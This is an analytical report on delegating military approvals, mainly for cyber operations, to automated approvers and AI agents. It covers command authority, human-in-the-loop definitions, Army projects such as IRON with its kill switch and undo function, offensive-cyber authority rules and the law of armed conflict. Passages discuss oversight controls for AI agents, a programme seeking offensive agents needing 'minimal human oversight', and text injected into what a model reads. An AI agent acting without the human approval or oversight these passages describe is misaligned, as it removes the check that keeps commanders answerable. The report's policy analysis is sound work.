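# Delegating Tactical Approvals to Automated Systems in Military Command

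## Approval, delegation and automated approvers in military command

In a military organisation, an approval is a decision by someone with authority that a specific proposed action may go ahead. For example, a patrol leader may ask to enter a building, or a network defender may ask to disconnect a server. No commander can answer every such request personally, so commanders delegate some of them to subordinates. Armed forces have long-established practices for delegating approvals to people, but few for delegating them to an automated approver, which is software that gives or refuses approval without a human deciding the individual case. The software may be a set of fixed rules or an AI model.

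Speed is the main reason to try automating approvals. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that processing satellite imagery for strike recommendations once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute with a US targeting platform called the Maven Smart System. Human approval then becomes the slow step, and commanders come under pressure to hurry or automate it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 worried about approvals being hurried. By comparison, approval of offensive cyber operations, which are military actions to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's computer systems or data, has stayed with senior officers or higher.

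### What a commander hands down, and what stays

Command authority is the lawful power that a commander holds over subordinates by rank and appointment. Each commander receives authority, within limits, from the commander above and may delegate it, which means passing part of it to the commander below. For example, a battalion commander might let her company commanders approve their own patrols but keep the approval of artillery fire near a village for herself. She can expand, narrow or withdraw what she has delegated.

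A commander who delegates authority remains responsible for how it is used. She chose the delegate, set the limits, and could have withdrawn the authority at any time. Her own superior also needs one person to question when something goes wrong. If responsibility passed down with authority, any commander could get rid of an awkward decision by assigning it to someone junior. US joint targeting doctrine applies the same principle to machines. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools their staff use.

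Delegating to software does differ from ordinary delegation in one way, because it doesn't add a second answerable person beneath the commander. A human delegate answers for his own conduct too.

Much modern delegation is called mission command. The commander states her intent, meaning the purpose of the operation and the result she wants, and subordinates decide how to achieve it as conditions change. Matei and Reed quote ADP 6-0, the US Army's doctrine publication on mission command, which describes an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". They treat the commander's intent as constraining subordinates' separate decisions so that they serve the same purpose.

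Mission command is a fair but limited precedent for automated approval. It shows that armies already accept thousands of decisions that the commander never sees, but under ADP 6-0 it depends on competent subordinates, mutual trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant who is ordered to hold a bridge and finds it has collapsed will ask himself what his commander wanted it for. A program that checks requests against a list of conditions cannot do this, so its commander has to turn her intent into explicit conditions beforehand, and the list will omit whatever she fails to foresee.

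Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom force may be used. They are separate from delegated authority, and an approval usually has to satisfy both. An officer with full authority to approve a strike still may not approve one that the rules forbid, and a soldier whom the rules permit to fire may have no authority to call in aircraft. An automated approver would therefore need to check each request against both its own delegated authority and the rules of engagement. Some of those rules depend on facts that software can look up, such as a place or a time of day, while others require a judgment about hostile intent.

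### Recommending, approving, carrying out, stopping

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. One reason is that the word "autonomous" covers several functions, including recommending an action, approving it, carrying it out and being able to stop it. A system can be autonomous in one of these and wholly dependent on people in another.

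In a small case from network defence, a computer on a military network is exchanging data with an outside address that looks hostile, and there is a request to block the connection.

| Function | A human does it | A machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | An analyst notices the traffic and asks for a block | Detection software scores the traffic and files the request |
| Approve | The watch officer reads the request and says yes | Software checks the request against the commander's conditions and returns a yes |
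| Carry out | An administrator enters the new firewall rule | A management tool sends the rule to the firewall |
| Stop | The watch officer cancels the rule or removes it later | A timer lifts the block after an hour, or a monitor lifts it when a protected service fails |

Each row is a separate choice, so even this request allows sixteen arrangements. The acting system is whatever carries out the block, and it may be the same software as the automated approver. Whether they are the same matters for safety, because an acting system that approves its own requests has no outside check.

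Several US Army tools only make recommendations. According to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025), GHOSTCREW helps the Army's red teams, the specialists who attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses. It predicts lines of attack and suggests responses, and the operators make the final decision. Garrett's *Speed as a Weapon* (2026) describes NimbusAI, which finds threats in the Army's network data so that soldiers can spend their time deciding how to intercept them.

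A system meant only to recommend can gradually take over approval without anyone deciding that it should. Matei and Reed cite a warning from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could reverse the command relationship, with AI systems in effect commanding human teams. If a watch officer approves all 400 machine-generated requests in a shift, the software in practice holds the approval authority that is formally his. A recommending tool also determines which requests reach him, and he cannot approve a response to a threat that the tool never showed him.

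The Army is now seeking a system that would do more than recommend actions. Project Griffin is a pilot for an AI-driven capability called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. According to the Army's call to industry, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON is to analyse the context when suspicious behaviour meets specified thresholds. It is then to trigger a response, such as blocking traffic or isolating a computer, through security tools already on the network. IRON would fill the first three rows of the table, and humans would keep some control over the fourth. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that the Army also asked for confidence thresholds that administrators can set and adjust by hand, a complete audit trail, a "master kill switch" for pending actions at the higher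 tiers, and an "undo" function.

The kill switch helps only while an action is still pending, and the undo function helps only if the action is reversible. A temporary firewall block can be reversed, but many offensive cyber operations cannot, since withdrawing a command does not restore an adversary's deleted data. IRON is at an early stage. In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

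### In the loop, on the loop, and approval by class

Official discussions of human control mostly use two phrases. A human is "in the loop" when the system must wait for a human to approve each action, and "on the loop" when the system proceeds unless a human supervisor stops it. Of the four functions, the human in the loop holds approval, while the human on the loop holds only the power to stop.

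Officials do not always use the phrases so strictly. The joint targeting doctrine, as Bloomberg quotes it, describes human-in-the-loop systems as those "in which a human initiates actions". Initiating is a weaker test than approving. If an operator switches on a defensive tool on Monday and it blocks 300 connections by Friday, she has initiated all of those blocks without individually approving any of them.

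Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" fits well when a commander approves a class of actions in advance. Suppose a commander signs an order on Monday that lets software block any connection from an ordinary office computer to an address on the command's list of hostile addresses, for up to one hour at a time. Early on Thursday morning the software finds such a connection and blocks it. Nobody was in the loop, because no human approved that particular block. Somebody was on the loop only if a supervisor was awake, saw the request and could have halted it in the fraction of a second available. Yet it would be odd to say that no human decided on the block, since the commander had authorized blocks of this kind and left the individual cases to the software.

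Armed forces routinely decide in advance how to handle a class of cases and leave people to apply the decision. Rules of engagement are a set of such decisions, which a sentry applies to each approaching car. An automated block can likewise rest on a human decision, but how much of that decision the commander made depends on how much judgment is needed to apply her order to a particular case. The order above requires very little, because the software looks up an address on a list and checks what kind of computer is contacting it. If the commander had written "block connections that appear hostile", she would have left nearly the whole decision to the software. Both orders delegate approval of blocks to software, so they would look the same on an organisation chart.

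An error in a class decision can also be repeated many times, whereas a watch officer who misjudges one request makes one mistake. If the commander's list wrongly includes the address of an allied hospital, the software will cut off the hospital every time a computer on the network tries to reach it, until someone notices.

### Fixed rules and a language model's judgment

An approver built from fixed rules compares each request with written conditions, so the same request always gets the same answer. A lawyer can read the conditions before the system goes live, and a tester can try them one by one. The approver can fail in cases that nobody foresaw. For example, if a formerly hostile internet address now belongs to a company that hosts the Army's payroll, the rule still blocks it.

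A language model, software trained on very large amounts of text, can process a request in ordinary language along with its context, and might detect the change of owner. That flexibility is the argument for using a model, but it also means that nobody can list in advance what the model will approve. A small change in wording may change its answer, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced that answer. An adversary may also manage to insert text into the material the model reads. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, described a broader form of that problem. DefenseScoop reported that he told industry that vulnerable agents on the network would leave the Army more exposed than before.

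The word "agentic" often makes the choice less clear. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, writing in the *Cyber Defense Review*, note its recent use for systems that run on language models and can act without direct human oversight. This use describes how a system acts, so an agentic system could still need permission from a fixed-rule approver. That pairing is sensible when the acting system is hard to predict.

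Many real designs will combine fixed rules with judgment, which can make them look more rule-bound than they are. A rule such as "approve the block if confidence exceeds 90 per cent" still depends on judgment if a model produces the confidence score. A reviewer could confirm that the software obeys the rule perfectly without having checked that judgment. The Army describes IRON as combining thresholds with an AI-driven assessment of whether a threat is genuine, so anyone reviewing it would need to know where the numbers come from.

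Fixed rules are the better default when a commander can specify exactly which class of approvals she is delegating. The case for using a language model is strongest when she cannot, but that is also when she knows least about what she has delegated.

### What the US military does now

The joint targeting doctrine is the US armed forces' procedure for deciding what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, so this paragraph relies on Bloomberg's account of it, as carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisions a move from human-in-the-loop systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own advances may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without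 human oversight and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but it does not supply the ethical guidelines it calls for.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns future operations, because the official was describing current practice. The statement also covers only "critical" decisions, a term it does not define, which leaves room for automated approval of the rest. The existing policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is similarly open to interpretation.

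US Army Cyber Command runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about eight to ten people under a lieutenant colonel, to build AI agents for the command's various jobs. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the group had agents imitating human workflows in about 45 days, and by August the command was running 17 agentic mission elements that search the military network every day. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said at the same time: "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." Approving an action means accepting its risk, so his statement implies that the command had no automated approver for anything that carried real risk.

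Eubank's method borrows from how the Army treats new soldiers. Each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, and goes on missions "with a human watching", as he put it in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. This is a reasonable attempt to reproduce the competence that mission command requires of subordinates. It does less to build shared understanding, because a qualification record shows only how an agent performed on the tasks tested.

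By October Eubank was saying that all work had a human in the loop, and that the command would give the agents more autonomy as they proved themselves. He also said, in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, that every machine team checks in daily with its human team, which checks its work. A daily check is a review, and it meets the strict definition of "in the loop" only if the agents wait for it before they act. His remarks leave it unclear whether they do. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports his claim that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a single daily check would have to cover about three months of human work.

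Ceder also describes a governance board inside the command that decides whether an agent may go on to perform a given task unsupervised. This is approval by class, given by a committee instead of a commander. The board will face hard choices, since the Army has not decided which response actions agents may take even on its own part of the network. "Are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" Eubank asked in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

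His command is meanwhile seeking much less supervised agents. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that The Intercept obtained documents on a programme for mainly offensive agents, and that the project page of the non-profit developing them with the command says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

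## How offensive cyber actions are approved, and what senior sign-off costs and protects

An AI agent that attacks an adversary's network needs approval from someone with the authority to give it, and few people in the US armed forces have that authority. Commanders can delegate only the authority they hold, so a Marine colonel who may not approve a cyber attack herself cannot delegate that decision to software. The rules about which humans may approve attacks therefore limit what an automated approver could do at each level of command.

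### From the White House to the combatant commands

Until 2018, the president held much of the authority to approve offensive cyber operations under an Obama-era order, Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich, then deputy director for global operations on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, described the process in Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain*. A proposal went through the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for coordinating security policy, moving from a policy coordination committee to a deputies' committee and then to a principals' committee. "In effect, anyone could stop the process at any point," Grynkewich said.

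Approval then had to be passed back down. Carvelli (2018), an Army major working in joint planning, described the steps in *A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities*. The operational commander asked the president or the Secretary of Defense for approval. If it was granted, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the authorization to US Strategic Command, which delegated execution to the head of US Cyber Command, the military's main organisation for cyber operations.

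President Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The memorandum is still classified, so the public knows it mainly through officials' descriptions. According to Grynkewich, it lets the president delegate authority for a particular mission to the Secretary of Defense, within policy constraints. He expected the Secretary to then delegate to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run operations for a region or function. How much authority is delegated depends on the mission, and some decisions always stay with the president. Grynkewich said it would be a while before authority reached sergeants.

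NSPM-13 also moved the military's required consultation with other agencies from the NSC's process to a Defense Department one. Grynkewich said this seemingly minor distinction makes "all the difference in the world" to speed. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, similarly argued in a 2021 paper that the memorandum reinforces each delegation by letting the official who receives the authority run the coordination and approval process. DefenseScoop's *Are DOD’s rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?* quotes the paper.

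Congress removed a separate obstacle in the same year. US law puts covert action under special procedures but exempts "traditional military activity", and some agencies could object that a secret cyber operation was covert action. Congress clarified that cyber operations by the military count as traditional military activity. According to DefenseScoop, it also in effect authorized force in cyberspace to "disrupt, defeat, and deter" active campaigns of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Both measures concern what the military may do and do not specify which officer must approve it.

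It is unclear whether the framework has changed since. Sources told DefenseScoop that officials in the Biden administration tried to reverse parts of it. Katherine Sutton, now the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told senators in May 2025 that the 2018 measures needed re-evaluating because attacks were getting faster and AI was arriving. That December, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the White House planned to re-examine NSPM-13, citing unnamed sources who cautioned that some of the plans might change.

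The national cyber strategy that followed in March 2026 settled little in public. *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* (Ferren) counts only four pages of substance in it, and *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* (CSIS) notes that much of the implementation plan is classified. In April, Sutton told a House committee that her office was writing a further strategy for the Pentagon (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, 2026). *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 2 September that the Pentagon strategy was close to release.

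The White House does not appear to have announced a replacement for NSPM-13 by early October 2026, though a classified one could exist. On 22 September, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the Secretary of Defense), told Cyber Command to counter foreign threats to elections. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*, the command is to use its existing authorities. That wording is consistent with either an unchanged framework or a secretly revised one.

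### Does a general approve every action?

No published US rule appears to require a general or admiral to approve each offensive cyber action. The nearest thing to one is a description by Shankar (2023), a Marine lieutenant colonel, who writes in *Offensive Cyberspace Operations* that authority generally rests with geographic combatant commanders, Cyber Command or the service-level components, such as the Army's own cyber command. Generals and admirals lead these organisations, which suggests that approval usually comes from someone of that rank. But a headquarters can hold an authority without its commander signing every request, and Shankar does not say who signs.

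"Action" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a whole operation or a single step within it. To disable an air-defence network, a team may need to steal a password, move through a dozen computers, install a program and run it. A general who approves the plan approves the whole operation, and the team may then take hundreds of steps without asking her again. The public record doesn't show how finely senior officers divide operations for approval. Advance approval of each operation by a general officer is therefore best treated as a model case, not a documented rule.

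The public record is much clearer for a civilian programme. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that allows vetted private companies, under government control, to hack foreign criminal networks. According to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026), a company needs written approval for each operation from the programme's two executive directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum covers law enforcement, so it is weak evidence of how the military approves attacks, but it shows that the same administration kept case-by-case human approval while widening who may carry out an attack.

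### What senior sign-off protects

The usual argument for requiring senior approval is the risk of escalation. An adversary that finds an intruder in a military network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying, preparing an attack or already carrying one out, and it may respond as if the worst of these were true. Corn told DefenseScoop that international law is unclear about which cyber activities cross the threshold that permits a forceful response. In physical combat, by contrast, long-standing policy has let troops shoot back when shot at. A senior official is more likely to know what else is happening between the two governments at the time.

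Officials were once so worried about this that they treated offensive cyber operations like nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop calls the analogy a flawed model "as history has borne out", and that must be right for most operations, since flooding a website with traffic does not start a nuclear war. But the military conducted very few operations before 2018 and has conducted the later ones under senior control, so this history contains little evidence about how adversaries would react to large numbers of attacks approved by junior officers or by software.

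Attacks can also spread to third parties. The usual example is Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to disable Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States and Israel allegedly built it with some of their best people, and it still spread around the world. Carvelli acknowledges that its makers did not fully know its effects before they released it. Senior approval did not prevent this, so the example is a stronger argument for caution with cyber weapons than for requiring any particular approver. At most, a senior approver can insist on more testing and weigh a risk to foreign companies that a tactical commander might never consider.

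A better argument for senior sign-off is that an attack can cut off intelligence. An agency may have spent years getting quietly into the system that a commander now wants to disrupt. Once the attack starts, the system's owners will look for intruders, and the agency may lose its access. The attacking unit may also lose the use of its code, which can take years to write. Shankar notes that the code is unlikely to work again after an adversary discovers it, and that it can teach the adversary something. The commander who asks for the attack gets the benefit, but much of the harm falls on agencies and future operations that she may know nothing about, so someone above her has to weigh the two.

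Agencies also have reason to overstate that cost. In a War on the Rocks article written soon after Cyber Command became an independent command in 2018, the writer complains that intelligence agencies tended to delay or block the command's tools to protect their own collection. The writer would have understood this if the agencies had been supplying a steady stream of useful intelligence, but says they weren't. Senior sign-off is useful here only if the senior person can overrule both the agencies and Cyber Command.

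Finally, one agency's cyber operation can interfere with another agency's work. If Cyber Command shuts down a server, it may destroy evidence that investigators were collecting for an arrest. DefenseScoop reports that NSPM-13 includes provisions to prevent such conflicts. The August 2026 memorandum requires procedures for the same purpose, and ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* lists the parties as federal law enforcement, the intelligence community, and the State, Treasury, War and Justice departments.

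The facts needed to judge these risks lie mostly outside the unit that makes the request. A lieutenant with excellent judgment would still not know that an intelligence agency was reading mail on the target server, and an automated approver would not have that information unless someone supplied it. Supplying it is awkward because a list of off-limits servers also shows where the United States is spying. A senior officer also has lawyers at hand to check the legal duties that apply to any attack, and her signature is a clear event to report to Congress.

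Tom Wingfield, a RAND researcher who was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy from 2019 to 2021, expects the need for oversight to shrink. He told DefenseScoop that most of that need comes from three problems: knowing what to hit, having a weapon or an access that can hit it, and confining the effects to the immediate area. As the military gets better at solving them, he argues, it can move at speeds closer to those of physical combat. His argument is persuasive about spread to third parties but less so about escalation and intelligence, because an attack that hits exactly the intended server can still alarm an adversary or end an intelligence agency's access.

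### What it costs

Carvelli describes a commander who can achieve the same effect by bombing a building or by releasing a virus on the router inside it. The commander can approve the bombing on her own authority within minutes, but for the virus she must ask the president or the Secretary of Defense, which takes hours to days. If she needs the effect by nightfall, she will choose the bomb, even though the virus might have killed nobody.

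The most serious objection to senior sign-off is that a rule meant to avoid harm in cyberspace can cause more harm on the ground. The comparison depends on two large assumptions, that the virus is ready and that the router is reachable, and Carvelli was describing the process before NSPM-13. Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, a former head of US Army Cyber Command, supported the general point in 2017, when he said that using cyber was in some cases harder than using physical force and that it should not be.

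Delay can also make a team miss its opportunity, because a password changes, a commander's phone leaves the network, or a raid begins before the decision arrives. A cyber operator with 20 years' experience, writing in War on the Rocks, recalls hostage recoveries and embassy evacuations in which half an hour was too little time for the cyber team to act.

The least visible drawback of senior sign-off is that some commanders stop asking. Carvelli says that operational commanders shy away from cyber attacks because the authority to approve them sits so far above. Five years later, Shankar described much the same behaviour among Marines, writing that requesting support can be so arduous that units often assume the capability is unavailable. Because requests that nobody makes leave no record, a headquarters that counted only a handful of refusals might conclude that its approval process was working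 well, when its subordinates had given up on it.

Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber operations, argued in June 2025 that restrictive rules of engagement were stopping Cyber Command from responding properly to China. His complaint overlaps with the one about senior sign-off but needs a different remedy, because delegating approval does not change what the rules forbid.

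### Two proposals for moving authority down

Carvelli proposes that national leaders approve certain types of attack in advance and leave operational commanders to decide when to use them. He would limit the delegated authority to attacks with reversible effects, and he names four.

| Preapproved attack | What the attacker does | How the attacker reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service | Uses many compromised computers to overwhelm a website or server | Stops the traffic |
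| Cryptographic | Encrypts key programs so that only the attacker can unlock them | Decrypts them |
| Obfuscating | Rearranges software and data in a way only the attacker knows | Puts them back in order |
| Resource deception | Makes the adversary believe that something is damaged | Reveals that nothing was altered |

Reversibility is an attractive condition because the main difficulty is predicting where an attack will spread, and a reversible attack can be undone if it spreads unexpectedly. Carvelli argues that the condition would also give national leaders more control, since they would choose the methods beforehand, which they do not do for each bomb.

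His own example shows where the condition falls short. He suggests encrypting the programs that run North Korea's two oil refineries, then decrypting them when the United States wants fuel supplies to resume. The attack would cut fuel for farming as well as for military vehicles, and decrypting the programs would not restore a harvest that farmers missed for lack of diesel. Reversal also requires the attacker to have kept the key and to be able to reach the machines. While the attack is under way, an adversary has no reason to believe that its effects are temporary. Only the denial-of-service attack is straightforward to stop, and its victims still lose the hours when the service was down.

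Carvelli responds to the objection that cyber weapons are inherently unpredictable by saying that knowledge of them is growing quickly and damage estimates are becoming more accurate. He gives no measurements of accuracy, so this is mostly a prediction. He has a stronger reply to the objection that operational staffs cannot design such weapons, which is that most targets run commercial software for which ready-made tools could exist, and that Cyber Command has teams to help. Relying on those teams, however, moves some of the work back to the headquarters that he wants commanders to depend on less.

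The proposal is an example of approval by class, with a human commander applying it to each case. Replacing that commander with software would be harder than the table suggests. A program can recognise "denial of service" as a category, but judging whether the effects on a particular refinery, port or hospital are reversible requires knowing what people use it for.

Shankar tries to turn part of the judgment into a number. He wrote his paper as a Marine Corps fellow at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research centre, and the *Marine Corps Gazette* published it in February 2023. It covers the Marine air-ground task force, which combines ground troops and aircraft under one commander. That commander typically controls her own bombs and rockets but has to ask a higher headquarters for cyber attacks. Shankar wants her to have the authority to launch a cyber attack herself if she stays within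 set boundaries and the chance of success is high enough.

Shankar's model divides an attack into five phases: studying the target, scanning it for weaknesses, gaining access, maintaining access, and clearing tracks. He links them in a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current phase. In the simplest version, each phase succeeds half the time, and a failure sends the attacker back to the start. With unlimited retries, every attack would eventually succeed, so the model is informative only with a deadline. Shankar adds one by estimating how long each phase usually takes and setting the longest time the commander will allow for it. He uses the exponential distribution, a standard formula for random waiting times, to calculate the chance that the phase finishes in time.

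Shankar applies the method to an invented case. A Marine commander will raid an enemy stronghold in 36 hours and wants to tamper with the enemy's phone messages first. She may approve the cyber attack herself if its chance of success exceeds 75 per cent. Her team has already studied and scanned the target, and the three remaining phases typically take three, six and five hours. She allows 12 hours for each. Shankar calculates a 77 per cent chance of success, so she may approve the attack herself if she also meets the other conditions.

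He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. If a phase takes *m* hours on average, the chance that it finishes within 12 hours is 1 − e^(−12/*m*). That gives 98 per cent for gaining access, 86 per cent for maintaining it and 91 per cent for clearing tracks. Multiplying the three gives 77 per cent. This calculation doesn't use the chain or its returns to the start.

A one-hour error in a single estimate can change who decides. If maintaining access takes seven hours on average instead of six, the result falls to 73 per cent and the commander has to ask permission. Shankar had no real operations on which to base his estimates, and he calls for the military to compile unclassified historical data that could be used for them. Until it does, his paper demonstrates a method but provides no evidence that Marine commanders would choose well.

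A more basic limitation is that the model measures only the chance that an attack works, while most of the reasons for senior sign-off concern what happens if it does work, or if it works somewhere it shouldn't. An attack could have a 95 per cent chance of success and still end an intelligence operation. Shankar partly recognises this. He says the score should not be the only basis for a decision, and he would consult higher authority about attacks that could cause widespread unintended disarray, and perhaps about any that spread beyond enemy military networks. He also hopes later models will estimate collateral risk. Under those conditions, the score is used only to filter out attacks that would waste scarce code, and people still judge the potential harm.

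Shankar supports delegation with a precedent from electronic warfare, the jamming and deceiving of radios and radars. In the 1970s only commanders at the highest levels could authorize it, and they passed that authority down as more people understood the risks. He also wanted separate leaders for Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence agency, because he thought intelligence culture was too cautious for tactical work. That had not happened as of September 2026, when General Joshua Rudd led both.

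### Whether the signature was the bottleneck

Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting commander of Cyber Command, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that NSPM-13, which moved approval from the White House to the Pentagon, had "increased our ability to execute cyber operations tenfold". If he is right, delegation produced that increase without automation.

Hartman's tenfold figure refers to the "ability" to execute operations, which may not mean a count of them, and DefenseScoop reports no data behind it. He was also defending a process that his command relied on. The starting point was very low, so a tenfold rise might mean an increase from a few operations to a few dozen. Congress changed the law in the same year, which makes it difficult to credit the memorandum alone. The claim is good evidence that the old process held operations back, but a weak basis for estimating what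 further delegation would achieve.

Experts who spoke to DefenseScoop thought the main constraint before 2018 was a lack of clear authority, and afterwards a shortage of trained people. Sutton told Congress in 2026 that the department's way of building cyber talent had not kept pace for several years, and that it had trouble recruiting, training and keeping skilled operators. The operator in War on the Rocks blames the way the force was designed, around intelligence work that unfolds over months. Pushing authority down is one of three changes he wants.

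Coordination with civilian agencies can also delay operations. A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that Cyber Command, which works around the clock, can find a target on a Saturday night, when most of the civilian officials it wants to consult are at home. It must then either violate the framework or wait for them to return. A duty officer at each agency would help, but an automated approver at Cyber Command would not, because it would still need answers from the civilian agencies.

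Corn objects to processes that let participants block a decision they don't have to answer for, which he calls "a design flaw, not a feature". In his view, an agency that opposes an operation should inform the decision-maker, who should then decide within the time available. His argument for disciplined delegation applies to software as much as to people. If six agencies can each veto a request before it reaches the automated approver, automation speeds up only the step that was already the quickest.

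Wingfield sees more room for AI, though mostly in reporting. He wants it to give senior leaders a clearer view of operations and to build in limits, replacing what he calls "clunky 20th century techniques for reporting and waiting for permission". That could speed up approval while keeping the decision with a human. For offensive operations, this is the more promising use of AI in the near term because it doesn't rely on software to weigh the risk of conflict escalation.

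### A queue at one officer's desk

Even when the signature is the bottleneck, the delay can behave in unexpected ways. Suppose, using invented numbers and the standard assumptions of queueing theory, that requests arrive at random and one officer handles them in order of arrival. The time she needs for each decision also varies at random, but she can decide six an hour on average. The mean time from request to decision, in hours, is 1 divided by six minus the average number of requests that arrive per hour, or 1/(6 − arrivals per hour).

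| Requests reaching the officer per hour | Share of her time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours |
| 10 | More than she has | Grows without end |

An officer who takes ten minutes on average to decide a request can keep up with five requests an hour, but each request then takes an hour on average, including the wait. At 5.9 requests an hour, the average rises to ten hours, even though she works just as fast. She is nearly always busy, so she has little spare time to clear the backlog after a bad half-hour. At ten requests an hour, the backlog grows by four requests every hour.

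Suppose software automatically approves 60 per cent of those ten requests. Four an hour still reach her, and their mean time to a decision is 30 minutes. Even these requests are decided sooner, because they no longer wait behind the others. This is the strongest argument for automating simple approvals even if a human still decides every difficult one.

The model leaves out a great deal, including that some requests take longer to review than others. Software would handle the easy ones. Suppose those six take the officer five minutes each and the four hard ones take 17.5 minutes each, which still averages ten. After automation, she has four hard requests an hour, or 70 minutes of work for every 60 minutes at her desk. The queue still grows without end, and a commander who planned on the 30-minute figure would face much longer delays.

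The number of requests also depends on how quickly they are approved. Units will ask more often if approval becomes quick and give up if it is slow, so a queue that should be growing without end may look healthy because half the people who needed a decision have stopped asking. The model also ignores urgency, night shifts and the consultation required before a request reaches the approving officer. It doesn't account for the harm from wrong approvals, so an officer who approved every request immediately would score best.

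It also leaves out the obvious alternative of adding a second officer. Two officers with the same authority, sharing one queue and each deciding six requests an hour, would handle all ten with a mean time of about 33 minutes. That is nearly as quick as the automated version, and a human would still decide every case. The difficulty is finding a qualified second officer and a commander who will trust her with the authority.

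## Approvals that law and policy reserve for a human

Some approvals are reserved decisions, meaning that only a named human may give them, so a commander may not hand them to software even when requests are piling up. Treaties and customary law impose some of these reservations, which bind a commander whatever her superiors prefer. Government policy imposes others, which a president or defence secretary can rewrite at any time. Campaigners, many governments and at least one AI company want further reservations that no general law yet contains.

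### What the law requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it broadly accepts the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

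Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked in a town. Under the rule of distinction, she may attack the truck because it is a military objective, but she may not aim at the civilians or shops around it. Proportionality forbids the attack if she expects civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. The rule of precautions requires her to do everything feasible to verify that the truck is what she thinks it is, and to choose a weapon and time that spare civilians as far as feasible. She must also call off the strike if it becomes apparent she was wrong.

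Article 57(2) of the protocol places the duties to verify and to weigh on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, since software can't owe a legal duty, and the US Defense Department's law-of-war manual also treats the rules as binding persons, not weapons. If an automated system approves a strike, the duties stay with the commander who delegated the approval and the staff who planned the strike. A human pilot flying the mission also has a duty to break off if he sees a school bus beside the target. Automated approval is therefore legally safer when a human pilot carries out the strike than when an autonomous weapon does.

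### A decision for each strike, or for a class of strikes

At least one human decision must stand behind every attack, but lawyers disagree about how close to the individual strike it has to be.

The protocol does not explicitly require a human to approve each strike. Those who read it as requiring this argue from what its duties involve in practice. An object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", and a truck that carried ammunition on Monday may carry flour on Thursday. A soldier's status can change faster, because soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, warns that autonomous weapons can't understand such signals from context as a human can. The duty to call off an attack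 also supports this reading, because it applies once a mistake becomes apparent, and a mistake may never become apparent if nobody is watching the strike.

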